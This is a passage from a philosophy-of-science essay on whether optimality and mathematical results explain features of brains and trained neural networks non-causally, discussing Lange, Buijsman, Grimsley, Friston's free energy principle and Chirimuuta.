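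Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that this answer and several like it fail. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, summarises two of his objections. The first is that an outcome described in enough detail does determine the facts that explain it. For example, if three children each got 7 strawberries and 2 were left over, there were 23 strawberries. The second is that ordinary causal explanations can be symmetrical too. If nobody had thrown a stone, the window would not have broken, and if the window had not broken, presumably nobody had thrown the stone.

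The fly example supports Lange. Once we fix the objective and the range of voltages, the response curve and the distribution of contrasts mathematically determine each other.

In the fly's case, the process that did the optimising blocks the reversal. If the contrasts in the woods changed, natural selection could eventually reshape the flies' responses, but changing the responses would not change the woods. Likewise, in the modular addition case, changing the penalty on weights leads training to produce different weights, but editing the weights does not change the penalty. This is a strong reason to accept part of the etiological reply, namely that an explanation of why a system has an optimal feature gets its direction from a causal process, even when a theorem identifies the optimum.

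Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, looks for the direction of an explanation in the theoretical context in which someone offers it. For the fly, the relevant theory would presumably be natural selection, which is a theory about causes.

Some narrower facts need no such process. If we ask why a triangular lattice takes fewer cells than a square one, the answer is geometry, whatever the brain's history. Craver and Povich warn, however, that one can produce mathematical explanations of this kind too easily. In the example of the flagpole, we can put the pole's height, the sun's angle and the straight path of light into the question. All that remains for the answer is the trigonometric fact that

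$$\tan\theta = \frac{\text{height}}{\text{length of shadow}}.$$

An ordinary causal explanation looks purely mathematical when the causal facts are already part of the question. Attwell and Laughlin's comparison of codes looks purely mathematical for the same reason when the question includes the energy costs. Philosophers who disagree about whether the explanation is causal may be answering different questions.

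Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that Lange's supposedly mathematical explanations are essentially causal. Craver and Povich conclude, more mildly, that mathematical necessity and facts about the world are two aspects of most scientific explanations, because every mechanism has to work within the limits of what is mathematically possible. This view fits the eight cases better than either extreme.

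### Networks as mathematical objects

Buijsman argues that trained networks are different because they are mathematical objects, which have no causes or effects. One reason to think they are mathematical is that a network is a function from inputs to outputs, which training fits to data. Another is that a network is software. The same network can run on many computers, and if a faulty chip gives a wrong answer, we blame the chip, not the network. So the network cannot be identical to what happens in any one machine. On this view, electrical events cause a screen to display an answer, but strictly speaking nothing inside the network causes its output.

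Buijsman still thinks that answers to what-if questions explain networks. The output depends on the input, and the function depends on the training data and procedure. He replaces "causes" with this kind of dependence in Woodward's conditions for an intervention, and finds that networks can meet the revised conditions. In one of his examples, facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data contained mostly lighter-skinned faces. More representative data greatly reduced the gap.

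His best case for a purely mathematical explanation is a result about fairness. Suppose a test for carriers of a disease detects a share $t$ of carriers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else. In a group where a share $b$ are carriers, it flags

$$tb + f(1-b)$$

of the group. If two groups have different shares of carriers, $b_1$ and $b_2$, the difference between the shares flagged is $(t-f)(b_1-b_2)$. This is zero only when $t = f$, which means that the test is no more likely to flag a carrier than anyone else. A test with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, for example, flags 34 per cent of a group in which 30 per cent are carriers, but only 18 per cent of a group in which 10 per cent are. A useful test therefore cannot have the same detection rate, the same false alarm rate and the same share of people flagged in both groups. No choice of training data, objective or architecture could avoid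 this.

The information bottleneck, another of Buijsman's examples, is weaker. He presents it as one possible explanation of why large networks do well on new data, but networks can do so without the compression phase it relies on.

Most explanations of trained networks depend more on training than the fairness result does. When researchers changed the reward for saying "I don't know", they ran a physical process under different conditions and got a network that behaved differently, which is an intervention in the ordinary sense. Training can also be described as a function that takes data, an objective and random starting weights and returns a trained network, but that description does not make it any less causal. The Hodgkin–Huxley equation likewise describes a physical process mathematically, and blocking sodium channels still stops the nerve impulse.

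Buijsman comes close to conceding this when he discusses the direction of explanation. Software runs in an order: the data must exist before training can use them, and training must finish before the network can process a new input. He suggests that explanations of networks can take their direction from this order, and that the order can rest on causation in the machines that run the software. If so, causation in the abstract network's physical copies provides the direction that Craver and Povich found missing from mathematics.

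Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, also favours non-causal explanations of networks, but for nearly the opposite reason. Grimsley argues that a deep network has so many interconnected units that nobody could change one without disturbing the others, so a surgical intervention is likely to be impossible. This confuses intervening on a network with understanding the result. A program can change a single weight and leave every other weight exactly as it was, which no physiologist can do with a synapse. The result may be very hard to predict or interpret, but Nanda and colleagues learned which frequencies a network used by removing single frequencies from its scores. Grimsley also describes a successful test of this kind, in which researchers scrambled the weights that were supposed to show which words in a film review mattered. The network's classification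 stayed the same, which showed that those weights made little difference.

Whether an explanation of a network is causal therefore depends on what we want to explain. It follows from arithmetic that a particular set of weights gives 2 for the inputs 3 and 4 modulo 5, but which weights the training run produced depended on causes, including choices an engineer could have made differently.

### A principle that every lasting system obeys

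The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is a limiting case for explanation by optimality. It applies to any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings over time, from a bacterium to a brain. Friston argues that such a system will behave as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy,

$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}.$$

Here $o$ is what the system senses and $s$ is a possible state of the world. $p(o,s)$ is the joint probability of $o$ and $s$ according to the system's model of the world, and $q(s)$ is the probability the system currently assigns to $s$.

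Suppose an animal hears a rustle. In its model, the joint probability of a rustle and wind is 0.08, and that of a rustle and a predator is 0.02. If the animal treats wind and predator as equally likely, $F$ is 2.53. If it correctly infers from its model that wind has a probability of 80 per cent, $F$ falls to 2.30. $F$ cannot fall further while the animal hears the rustle, because 2.30 is $-\ln 0.1$, which measures how surprising a rustle is when its total probability is 0.1. To reduce $F$ further, the animal has to act, for instance by moving somewhere quieter.

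If every lasting system obeys the free-energy principle, it is hard to see which what-if questions the principle answers. If a brain did not minimise free energy, the principle implies only that the brain would not last. It cannot explain why brains have grid cells and kidneys do not, since both obey it. It also does not specify the system's model $p(o,s)$, so an investigator who can choose the model after observing an animal can make almost any behaviour look like a way of reducing $F$.

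Friston and other defenders of the free energy principle accept that no experiment could refute it, and compare it to the principle of stationary action in physics. To predict a planet's path from that principle, a physicist must first specify the masses and forces, and can then test the prediction. Neuroscientists likewise must specify a model of the world and how neurons minimise free energy.

One such theory is predictive coding, in which higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones, and the lower areas return only the errors. Fuentes compares this with the methods engineers use to compress images, which save space because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Predictive coding can be used to answer what-if questions. For example, if a scene becomes more predictable, the error signals should get weaker.

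This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a way to construct theories, but it means that the explanations come from the theories. The principle is also a problem for the idea that greater necessity makes an explanation better. If Friston is right, it holds for every system that could last, yet we learn little from it about any one of them. The packing theorem is at least as necessary, but it ranks lattices that a brain might have had, and so helps to explain why the brain has one rather than another.

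### Simple models of complicated brains

Chirimuuta's later book, *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), gives a different reason for caution about non-causal explanation. She argues that the brain is too complicated to study without drastic simplification. Experimenters restrict what an animal can see and do, and modellers ignore most of what they could measure. The resulting models can be very useful, but she warns against assuming that the brain is as simple as a successful model.

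This challenges her earlier argument about efficient coding. A theorem holds exactly for the quantities in a model, but a brain matches those quantities only roughly. The packing theorem, for instance, applies to a perfectly regular lattice on a flat surface. Real grid patterns are often stretched, and the expected lattice did not appear in three dimensions. The theorem's necessity therefore does not extend to the claim that a rat's brain has a hexagonal map because such a map is best. That claim needs evidence that the model's simplifications leave out nothing important.

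Her warning matters less for the network that Morwani and colleagues analysed. The code specifies the network's inputs, units and weight penalty, so researchers can train exactly the kind of network that the theorem describes. The warning matters again when someone uses a trained network to explain a brain, because they must decide which features of the brain the network can leave out.
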